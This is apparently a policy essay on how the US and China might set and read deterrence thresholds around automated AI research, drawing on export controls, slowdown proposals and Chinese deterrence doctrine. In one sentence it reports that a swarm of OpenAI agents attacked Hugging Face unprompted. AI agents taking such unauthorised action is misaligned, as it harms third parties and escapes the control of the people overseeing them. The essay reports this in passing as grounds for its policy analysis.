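| AI designs and trains its successors for thirty days with no human approving the experiments | No publicly known case |

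If the United States declared a threshold in December 2026 based on code or working hours, American companies would breach it the same day. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was rising by more than three percentage points a month, so it may already have passed 50 percent.

Only a threshold close to full automation would leave American companies room to advance without crossing it, and perhaps not for long. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November that AI could not yet build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, but might be able to soon. OpenAI's target for an automated researcher was fifteen months away, though that system might work under enough human supervision to stay below the threshold.

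### Four ways out for the declaring state

Suppose the United States has publicly declared the thirty-day limit. In 2028 an American company tells the White House that it could finish its next model four months early if its agents ran the research alone for six weeks.

The president could forbid the laboratories to cross the threshold. The US government showed that it has some control over them in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. But a limit on one system may move the work to another. In August, OpenAI put its most capable model, Astra, under tighter security, and the following week the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59 percent. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, other models used about 85 percent of the freed computing power. A foreign government that watched only the company's total use of computing power would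 have seen almost no change.

She could claim an exception, perhaps by arguing that a democracy can be trusted with the result. Amodei uses similar reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects a pause in AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Beijing would probably take such an exception as confirmation that Washington wanted to dominate it. Unequal rules can last when the other side gets something in return, but China would get nothing from an exception that Washington simply announced. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, by contrast, recognises five nuclear powers, and most other countries accepted this in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament.

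An American president could redefine the threshold, for example by deciding that research counts as approved by a human if a human is able to stop it. A vague declaration would make this easier, which gives a leading state another reason to be vague. Obama's officials made a similar change when they stopped counting the movement of chemical weapons within Syria as a violation. But China would notice that the definition had changed just when an American company needed it to, and would have little reason to respect the new one.

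Finally, the president could let the company go ahead, accepting that this gave China grounds to act. Sagan counts the legitimacy of a response among the things that make a threat credible, so the president's own declaration would make a Chinese threat against the data centre more believable. Other governments would also find it harder to condemn an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang might accept this outcome, because they expected America's rivals to make such threats anyway, but the president would probably have trouble explaining to voters why China was using her declaration to justify one.

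A government could forbid the project most easily before the company had spent billions of dollars on it, so it should settle the rule for its own laboratories before announcing a threat against anyone else's.

### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

In September 2026 a president who wanted to restrain American laboratories would have had support from people running them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wanted auditors, government agencies and international bodies to enforce the safety policies that companies now set themselves.

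On 12 September Amodei made the same case at greater length in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate limits on the pace of AI and seek agreement with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

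The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In November Trump still opposed strong regulation. If his government had declared a threshold against fully automated AI research, it would have been threatening China over something that no federal law prevented American companies from doing.

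Amodei's November essay proposed a law that could narrow this gap. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future models. Anthropic said it would voluntarily observe a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improvement from January 2027. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h.

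A waiting period could be a useful basis for a declared threshold, although Häggström is probably right that two weeks will not make anyone safe. Laboratories in both countries could follow the same rule while continuing to train models. Anthropic's experiment would also give negotiators some idea of how such a rule works in practice, though it binds only one company, which can end the experiment at any time.

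### Restraint as a signal

Self-binding can also make a threat more effective. In the earlier calculation, if Beijing expected American laboratories to automate their research anyway, it would hold back only when the chance of being stopped was above 93 percent. If a binding limit on those laboratories raised the value of holding back from −40 to 0, a chance above 67 percent would be enough.

Patell and Guest discuss a different kind of self-binding, which they call demonstrating restraint. The United States would convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it had AI that made doing so easy. Their definition does not include limits on developing such AI. They argue that the purpose of this reassurance is to protect the United States from a preventive war, although some Americans might call it an undue concession. They also note that the United States sometimes designed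 its nuclear forces during the Cold War for stability rather than for winning.

A rival can check limits on development in time to react, but Patell and Guest warn that an aggressive state might tolerate the disadvantages of appearing restrained if it stood to gain enough in the end. An American government bent on domination could accept a two-month delay, keep most of its lead and break the limit at the end. A two-year delay would be far better evidence of good intentions, but it would give China two years to catch up.

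### The anti-satellite pledge

The United States has tried restricting itself before its rivals did in another field. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth, and called on other countries to make the same commitment.

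Canada followed within weeks, then New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea. More than thirty countries eventually joined, including every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to give up such tests.

However, only the United States, China, India and Russia had ever destroyed a satellite in this way, and of these only the United States made the pledge. India abstained on the UN resolution. China and Russia voted against it. They objected that the pledge left countries free to develop and keep the weapons, and they preferred their own draft treaty on weapons in space.

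None of the three is known to have conducted another destructive test in the three years after Harris's announcement. This is weak evidence that the pledge restrained them, because such tests were already rare and the debris endangers the testing country's own satellites too. The pledge may have made the next test more embarrassing, because a government that carried one out would be defying most of the world.

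The United States also gave up very little. It had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it had more satellites to lose than any other country. It would give up far more by pledging not to automate AI research, since American companies are spending heavily to do that. China would therefore learn more about American intentions from such a pledge, but fewer countries with serious AI programmes might be willing to copy it. A violation would also be much harder to detect than the destruction of a satellite, which leaves debris that several countries can track by radar.

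### If the rival does not follow

A country that trails in AI can exploit the leader's promise by continuing its own research. It can even make the same promise and lose nothing at first. If both countries agreed not to automate AI research, an American laboratory two months from doing so would have to change its plans immediately, while a Chinese laboratory two years away could continue as before. If China then broke the agreement once it reached the threshold, the American lead would be gone.

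*Against racing to AGI* sets out this view in numbers before arguing against it. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Only the order of these numbers matters to the paper's argument, but a reader can also use them to see what would have to change for a promise to make sense.

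The case for racing assumes that an American promise has no effect on China's choice. Suppose instead that China will certainly race if the United States does, but will hold back with probability *r* if the United States holds back first. Racing is then worth 2 to the United States and holding back is worth 3*r*, so the promise pays if *r* is above two thirds. A promise that lapsed once American intelligence saw China racing would be less of a gamble. If the lapse raised the American payoff from being exploited from 0 to 1.5, holding back would be worth

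3*r* + 1.5(1 − *r*) = 1.5 + 1.5*r*,

and *r* would only have to be above one third. But an escape clause also makes the promise less reassuring, so it might lower *r*, and American intelligence could mistake ordinary Chinese research for racing.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give some reason to think that *r* is fairly high. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should take safety measures, alone and with others, to avoid provoking a race. Lifland would go further and pause American AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that Washington was serious. If talks then failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

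The size of the American lead limits how much the United States can safely promise. With an eight-month lead, it could adopt Amodei's waiting period and still be ahead, even if China ignored the wait and gained about two months. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei making a similar argument, that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. That is reasonable for a modest slowdown, but Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and that the United States would therefore probably need an agreement with China.

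### Domestic compute thresholds as evidence of good faith

Some governments already have rules that apply once a company trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and to summarize for the state any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

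An American diplomat could cite the California law to show that American laboratories face some regulation. Its provisions on internal use are particularly relevant because automated AI research happens inside the company, often with unreleased models. But a developer that exceeds the law's limits can keep training, although it must file documents and manage risks. The limits are also based on the size of a training run, which is a poor guide to whether people approve the experiments that the finished model designs.

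China would also have reason to doubt that the rules Washington offered as proof would last. President Biden imposed a rule of this kind in October 2023, when he ordered companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the federal government. After winning the 2024 election, Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Existing compute thresholds are therefore better evidence that a government could monitor its laboratories than that it would stop them. A reporting rule closer to the forbidden activity would be more convincing. OpenAI itself thinks the law should require companies to track publicly how far they have automated their own research. If Washington adopted such a requirement and then made an American company delay a project because of its figures, China could weigh that sacrifice against the speeches about winning.

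## Export controls and sanctions as unspoken thresholds

Chinese officials can use US export controls to form an idea of what Washington would find intolerable, even without a presidential speech. Since October 2022 the United States has published detailed rules on which AI chips Chinese companies may not buy, and American companies have lost sales as a result. A Chinese analyst could reasonably infer that American officials fear what China would do with those chips more than they value the revenue.

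That inference is of limited use, because export controls mainly restrict what sellers may sell. China cannot learn from the chip rules what Washington would do if Chinese companies designed equally fast chips and made them with Chinese tools. A deterrence threshold is meant to make the rival hold back from something, whereas most export controls apply however the rival behaves.

Sanctions on named companies come closer to working as thresholds, because a company's own conduct can trigger them. In January 2025 the Commerce Department restricted the Chinese AI developer Zhipu's access to American technology by adding it to the Entity List, because it had helped to modernise China's military. Other Chinese laboratories could conclude that working for the army carries a penalty. But the department often lists many companies at once, which makes it harder to tell which act led to a penalty. It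 added 140 organisations in December 2024, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

Under the October 2022 rule, officials scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it was processing. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Sellers needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia cut the A100's connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800.

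CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that officials had put too much weight on connection speed and underestimated what companies could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* explains that the department dropped connection speed as a test in October 2023. The department also extended the rule to chips scoring 2,400 or more if they packed enough performance into a small area. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. It calculates far more slowly than Nvidia's H100 but reads its memory faster, so it is good at running trained models, a task that became more important once models began to reason at length.

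In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around export limits and it still let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Her warning had a clear trigger and response, but Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the limits, stayed on sale in China for the rest of her term.

The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rule mainly by China's military modernisation. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had given a broader reason, saying that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. If Sullivan's reason is the real one, the threshold of 4,800 has no special meaning. China could respect it only by staying behind, and Washington would have to keep adjusting it. One expert quoted by CNAS (2023), another Washington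 think tank, approved of this, writing that export controls would "remain a moving target".

| Date | What needed a licence | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips scoring 4,800 with 600 GB/s connections | Nvidia sold a version with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Chips scoring 4,800, and some scoring less | Nvidia sold the H20, scoring 2,368 |
| January 2025 | Weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more | Washington announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule |
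| April 2025 | The H20 | Washington agreed to license it in July |
| January 2026 | The H200, scoring about 15,800, now with a realistic chance of approval | China ordered few |
| November 2026 | Chips for data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies | China threatened countermeasures |

### Limits that Washington withdrew or sold

The January 2025 rule came closest to naming an intolerable kind of AI. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced unpublished models to most countries. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. But even this rule concerned where American models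 went, and China could still train its own. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS did not formally remove the control on weights until November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July the government agreed to grant licences, although the H20 was still as useful in a supercomputer as it had been in April. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

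Trump went further in December 2025 and allowed licensed sales of the H200, this time for a 25 percent share. The H200 scores more than six times as high as the H20. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the policy creates ambiguity and helps China build better models. China has shown little enthusiasm for either chip. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, and after the Shenzhen summit Bessent noted a "paucity of orders" for the H200, AsiaOne reports. He thought Chinese companies were trying to build their own chips instead.

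Lost sales resemble the sunk costs that can show a government's resolve, but most of the H20 loss fell on Nvidia's shareholders rather than on the president. The revenue-sharing deals weakened the signal further, because Washington now earns money from chip sales to China that it used to forbid.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies had long used forbidden chips by renting them. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlyTek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, rented access to A100s through third parties. Under the new rule, sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than 12 million points of computing power, on the same scoring system, to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS also added licence requirements for shipments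 to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except those to American-owned buyers.

Twelve million points is about 760 H100 chips. Running at 40 percent of full speed on 16-bit numbers, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the withdrawn rule on model weights. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*, the same rule let sellers supply eligible buyers with up to 26.9 million points a year without an individual licence, an amount officials did not consider a significant risk. That exception was not meant for Chinese companies, but 12 million points may still mark only the smallest customer worth checking, and probably does not mark the capability that Washington finds intolerable.

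The November rule contains an explicit threat. Data centres already above the limit must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster notes. The threat has a trigger, a deadline and a response, but it is addressed to companies, such as data-centre operators in Malaysia, rather than to the government in Beijing.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, treated it as a signal. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), he said it "sends a message to the CCP" that the United States is serious about closing loopholes, and that it would help protect America's lead in AI.

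The rule's timing suggests other motives. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it came out the day Trump left for Asia and a week after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia. Huang had faced scrutiny over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

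A Chinese official could therefore see the rule as a security measure, a response to a scandal or an opening bid in the trade talks. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it, and Treasury Secretary Bessent is also a leading trade negotiator with China. But in Shenzhen neither side is known to have discussed withdrawing the rule, and Bessent said afterwards that remote access had been "curtailed". This somewhat supports the security reading.

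### How China read the rules and replied

Chinese officials treated the November rule as an economic measure rather than a warning about dangerous AI. Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry called it economic coercion and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). This fits China's older complaint that the controls deny its right to development. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two leaders' consensus and that China would take countermeasures if Washington persisted.

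A week later, with the American rule still in force, the ministry extended its suspension of controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used to make chips and weapons, until 27 January 2027. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the ministry, called this a sign of goodwill and said that China's controls send "clear signals" that help companies prepare for changes in supply. Beijing did not appear to have carried out its threat by early December, and Washington may take the next one less seriously as a result.

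Some of them should not be discounted. China imposed the controls on those metals in December 2024, just after an American chip rule. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths, mainly in reply to Trump's tariffs. That October, ten days after Washington extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much broader controls, which covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Officials would also review case by case exports meant for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

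The October rule is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American chip limits, because it singles out foreign AI with "potential military uses" as a reason to withhold materials, though that phrase could describe almost any capable model. China suspended the rule after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. China has since extended its pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), from the newsletter Global Rift, notes that the April licensing requirement remains in force.

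The October controls worked fairly well as compellence. They put pressure on American industry, and China could lift them once Washington gave something in return, so they were poor evidence of what China would never tolerate. Rhodium Group's *All In* warned in 2023 that the United States was betting on diplomacy to contain an escalating cycle of retaliation. Diplomacy did contain it in 2025, but by getting both governments to treat technology controls as things to trade. The August package described in China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) includes controls on drones and a security review of imported printers and copiers. The review has no obvious connection with AI.

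Scholars from Tsinghua and Sichuan universities contributed to a study for China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a research network funded by the Dutch government. According to the study, export controls have grown from an arms-control tool into a way for great powers to keep strategic economic advantages. On that view, security and commerce are no longer separate motives, so a rival would be wrong to look for a single purpose behind a rule.

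### Copied models and an American recall

In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names the companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and judges that the Chinese government was probably aware. The accusation has some parts of a threshold, since it identifies an act, the companies responsible and a government that could stop them. The document recommends defensive measures to American companies but threatens no penalty. Two months later a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction.

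One defence the agencies recommend is a mild form of sabotage, in which American companies that suspect distillation subtly alter their models' answers so that the copier gains less. A Chinese laboratory whose new model disappoints may never learn whether the cause was training data degraded by an American company or a mistake by its own engineers.

The advisory's evidence is also uneven. It says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until late September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The wider accusation may still be right, but errors like this make it easier for China to deny. China's embassy had called a similar White House charge in the spring "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

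Washington came closer to naming a dangerous capability on 12 June 2026, when it ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not an American national. Anthropic disabled both models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. According to the legal site Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

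A foreign government would have struggled to predict the order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that only weeks earlier the White House had issued an executive order explicitly ruling out mandatory licensing. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who called the action "baffling" from an administration willing to loosen chip controls.

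The government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, first for a list of trusted organisations and then for everyone. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. In his letter to the company, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if it broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

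Lutnick's letter is a better conditional threat than anything Washington has publicly told Beijing. Anthropic knew what it had to do, what would happen if it failed, and what it would keep if it complied. Isaac Harris, head of the Frontier Security Institute, pointed out that nobody knew how the administration would handle equally dangerous models from China.

### Telling a security limit from a bargaining position

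The best evidence that a limit protects security is the government's refusal to trade it away for a valuable concession. Suppose Chinese officials think Washington's limits are equally likely to be about security or bargaining, and expect Washington to trade away a limit 10 percent of the time if they are about security and 80 percent of the time if they are about bargaining. After seeing Washington trade one away, the officials should put the chance that its limits are about security at 11 percent. If Washington then refuses two similar offers, that chance rises to 72 percent.

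Washington traded away its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip and sold access to the H200, but it has kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. A fair-minded Chinese analyst might conclude that the limit on the best chips is serious and that everything below it is negotiable. But the analyst still could not tell which use of AI the United States fears, because the same limit would protect its military, its companies' profits and its lead in AI.

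A rival can also infer the purpose of a restriction from the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic regained its permission by promising to find and report security problems, which is consistent with officials being worried about security. Washington let sales of the H20 chip to China resume in exchange for magnets and money. If Washington offered to sell better chips to Chinese data centres that admitted inspectors, Beijing would have more reason to believe that Washington cared about what happened inside them.

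A government that fears a capability should also try to close the other routes to it. The November rule therefore strengthens the case for a security motive, because a Chinese company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. Licensing the H200 in the same year weakens that case.

It can also be dangerous for a rival to read a restriction as more threatening than intended. In July 1941 President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. The order allowed officials to license oil sales, but they approved none, and historians still disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Although the freeze did not threaten an attack, Japan's leaders had perhaps two years of oil in reserve and concluded that they had to act before it ran out. China is in a much stronger position because it can make its own chips, but a government that expected to fall permanently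 behind might reason similarly.

If a president announced the thirty-day limit on unsupervised AI research in 2027, Chinese officials would interpret it with all this in mind. They might expect her to exempt a project in exchange for a trade deal, or to lower the limit once Chinese laboratories had adapted to it. If she meant it, they could exceed the limit while believing that they were negotiating.

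She would also need to choose the response carefully, because if China expected tighter chip controls anyway, it would lose nothing by crossing the limit. She could instead promise to keep controls as they were while Chinese laboratories respected the limit, and name the licences she would cancel if they did not. An official outside the trade talks could deliver the message and state that no purchase or tariff cut would win an exception. Beijing would probably doubt this until she had turned down an offer.

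## Differences between American and Chinese deterrence language

Most Chinese officials would discuss an American AI threshold in Chinese, where "deter" is usually translated with the broader term *weishe* (威慑). Dean Cheng, an American specialist on the Chinese military, points out that Thomas Schelling and other Western theorists distinguished deterrence from compellence, whereas *weishe* covers both.

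The Chinese term *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence," has a broad meaning. Senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, learn it from a PLA National Defense University textbook, *Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020). The chapter says *weishe* can be used to stop opponents from doing something or to force them to do what they must, and that the opponent submits in both cases. *Understanding Weishe* (Rice, 2025) argues that Western analysts cause confusion by sorting Chinese activities into Western categories, and describes the Chinese approach as a system of strategic coercion.

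If the president says that she wants to deter unsupervised AI research, she may mean that everything else is allowed. A Chinese officer who hears "deter" translated as *weishe* could reasonably expect her to demand inspections next, and a rival that expects further demands gains less by meeting the first one. A translator might therefore prefer *shezhi* (慑止), a narrower word that the textbook uses for keeping foreign armies from invading.

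Translators also make plain mistakes. The Chinese text of the chapter bases *weishe* on the principle of 后发制人, which means striking only after the other side has struck. In one passage of the published English version, the translator rendered this as "pre-emptive measures", which means almost the opposite, despite having translated the same phrase correctly a few paragraphs earlier.

### Deterrence that includes attacks

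American strategists often discuss nuclear, space and cyber deterrence separately. In the PLA textbook, these are parts of one effort that also includes conventional forces and "people's war", the mobilisation of the whole population. Diplomacy, economic pressure, law and propaganda support that effort.

The textbook describes eight methods, roughly from mild to severe. The first five are warlike statements, displays of weapons, exercises, troop movements and higher alert levels. The sixth is an attack on the opponent's communications, radars and computer networks. The seventh is closing off areas of sea or sky, and the eighth is a small missile strike on an isolated target.

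Many Americans would say deterrence had failed once missiles were in the air. In the textbook, a small strike still counts as *weishe* if it is meant to frighten the enemy rather than destroy its forces. MAIM's escalation ladder is similar in that limited sabotage can serve as a warning. If China disabled one American data centre, its commanders might think they had sent a signal while the American president thought they had started a war. The textbook warns of the danger and calls for strict control over such strikes.

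China might also respond to an AI threat in areas unrelated to AI, such as by holding naval exercises near Taiwan or restricting rare-earth exports. American officials who were watching only Chinese laboratories might not realise that these actions were a response.

The textbook names strength, resolve and communication as the basic elements of *weishe*, but not assurance. It says opponents should understand China's strength and resolve correctly, but recommends leaving them unsure of China's intentions, for instance by holding exercises that could be routine training or the start of an attack. A Chinese AI threshold written on these principles might convince Americans that China would respond if they crossed it, but not that they could avoid the response by complying.

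The textbook came out five years before MAIM, but it suggests how Chinese officers might classify the proposal. It describes Chinese deterrence as defensive and American deterrence as hegemonic and offensive, citing the doctrine of pre-emption as the best proof. A plan to sabotage a rival's laboratory before its project succeeds would closely fit that description of American deterrence. But the textbook also says China may use military means at any time when others threaten its development interests, and Beijing called its attacks on India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 defensive counterattacks. A Chinese government could therefore sabotage an American AI project and sincerely deny practising anything like MAIM.

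### Warnings in ascending order

*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) examines how China had warned its opponents in crises since 1950. It describes a fairly consistent system in which the wording gets stronger and the speakers more senior as a crisis gets worse.

China's mildest wording is that someone is "playing with fire". It later warns that its restraint is not weakness, and then that its forbearance has limits. The phrase 勿谓言之不预, usually translated as "don't say we didn't warn you", is near the top of the scale. The rank of the source matters more than the wording. A statement in the government's name outranks one from the Foreign Ministry, which outranks one from the ministry's spokesman. In *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, an editorial outranks a "commentator" article, and ordinary signed articles do not carry the leadership's authority.

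Beijing went through most of these steps before it invaded Vietnam.

| Date | Who spoke | Message |
|---|---|---|
| July 1978 | Regional officials | Protests about border incidents |
| 7 November | Foreign Ministry | Vietnam should not mistake restraint for weakness |
| 10 November | *People's Daily* editorial | "How far will you go?" |
| 13 December | Foreign Ministry | China's forbearance has a limit |
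| 25 December | *People's Daily* editorial | Vietnam should not complain later that it had no clear warning |
| 17 February 1979 | Government | China is "forced to counterattack" |

The December editorial came 54 days before the invasion, and Godwin and Miller judge that Beijing had by then decided to use force. The protests were about the border, but their timing matched events in a larger dispute. The November editorial appeared just after Vietnam signed a security treaty with the Soviet Union, and the December one coincided with Vietnam's full-scale assault on Cambodia. Stopping every border incident would probably not have satisfied Beijing. A Chinese protest about an accident at an American AI laboratory might likewise reflect a wider complaint, such as one about chip controls.

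China also used force after issuing warnings in Korea in 1950 and India in 1962. In 1995 and 1996, it fired test missiles into the sea, some close to Taiwan's largest ports. In 1999, when Taiwan's president described the island's relationship with the mainland as "special state-to-state", China's warnings became sharper than in any other crisis since the Cold War, but it did not attack. A high-level warning therefore shows only that war is possible.

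The absence of Chinese warnings has been a better guide to whether China will use force than their presence. The only case Godwin and Miller found in which China might have preferred surprise to warning was its seizure of some of the Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974, and even then it had made a threat earlier that month. But their cases end in 2004 and mostly concern armies. A government planning a cyberattack on a data centre would have good reason not to give a public warning.

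China's best-known warning phrase has lost some of its force. CNN (2019) traces it to *People's Daily*, which used it before China's wars with India and Vietnam. According to NDTV, Chinese media used it again during a 2017 border dispute with India, which ended without a war. In 2019 *People's Daily* directed it at the United States over rare earths, but China did not cut off exports that year. Jo's *If War Breaks Out, It's All Because of 'Independence'* describes its use against Taiwan in October 2020 as a warning at the level of a war notice, but no war followed. The China Project cites the analyst Samm Sacks, who had already noticed that several uses were not followed by severe action.

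The rare-earth commentary appeared under a pseudonym, so it carried little authority in Godwin and Miller's ranking. An American official who sees the phrase in a Chinese article about AI should first find out who wrote the article.

Chinese analysts have to learn a similar code. In Washington, "no option has been taken off the table" is a milder warning than "all options are on the table", although the two sentences literally mean the same thing.

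### Red lines, bottom lines and guardrails

Xi gave Biden four red lines when they met in Lima in November 2024: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. The Council on Foreign Relations interpreted the list as an attempt to set terms for Trump's second administration. The Lowy Institute thought no Chinese president had raised the list before, but China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs dates it to Xi's meeting with Biden in Bali in 2022. If the ministry is right, some specialists overlooked the red lines for two years.

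The English versions differ too. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout says the red lines "must not be challenged", while Xinhua's *Xi says U.S. must not cross four red lines* (2024) uses "challenged or crossed". A senator can challenge China's political system in a speech, but it is unclear what would count as crossing it.

Neither version of China's four red lines specifies how China would respond if one were crossed. American politicians constantly criticise China's human rights record and nobody expects a war over it, but the same list includes Taiwan, over which war is possible. An American who associates red lines with Obama's warning to Syria would wrongly assume that all four carry a similar threat.

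Chinese officials also speak of bottom lines. Roughly, a red line (红线) marks where someone else must stop, and a bottom line (底线) is the least the speaker will accept. Godwin and Miller use "bottom line" for the conditions under which Beijing threatened force over Taiwan, although the phrase sounds milder in English because people use it for accounts and haggling. Those conditions were a declaration of independence, foreign intervention to promote one and, from 2000, an indefinite refusal to negotiate. In January 2004 a Chinese official warned that Beijing's restraint "has a bottom line". Officials have also used "red lines" for ordinary regulation, including three debt limits for property developers in 2020, so neither term reliably shows how China would respond.

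The right to development is the Chinese red line most relevant to AI. In the Lima readout, China objects to one country depriving another of that right to keep its "leading status", and American officials had openly defended chip controls as a way to keep a large lead. An American threshold against some kinds of AI research could therefore cross this red line as soon as it is announced.

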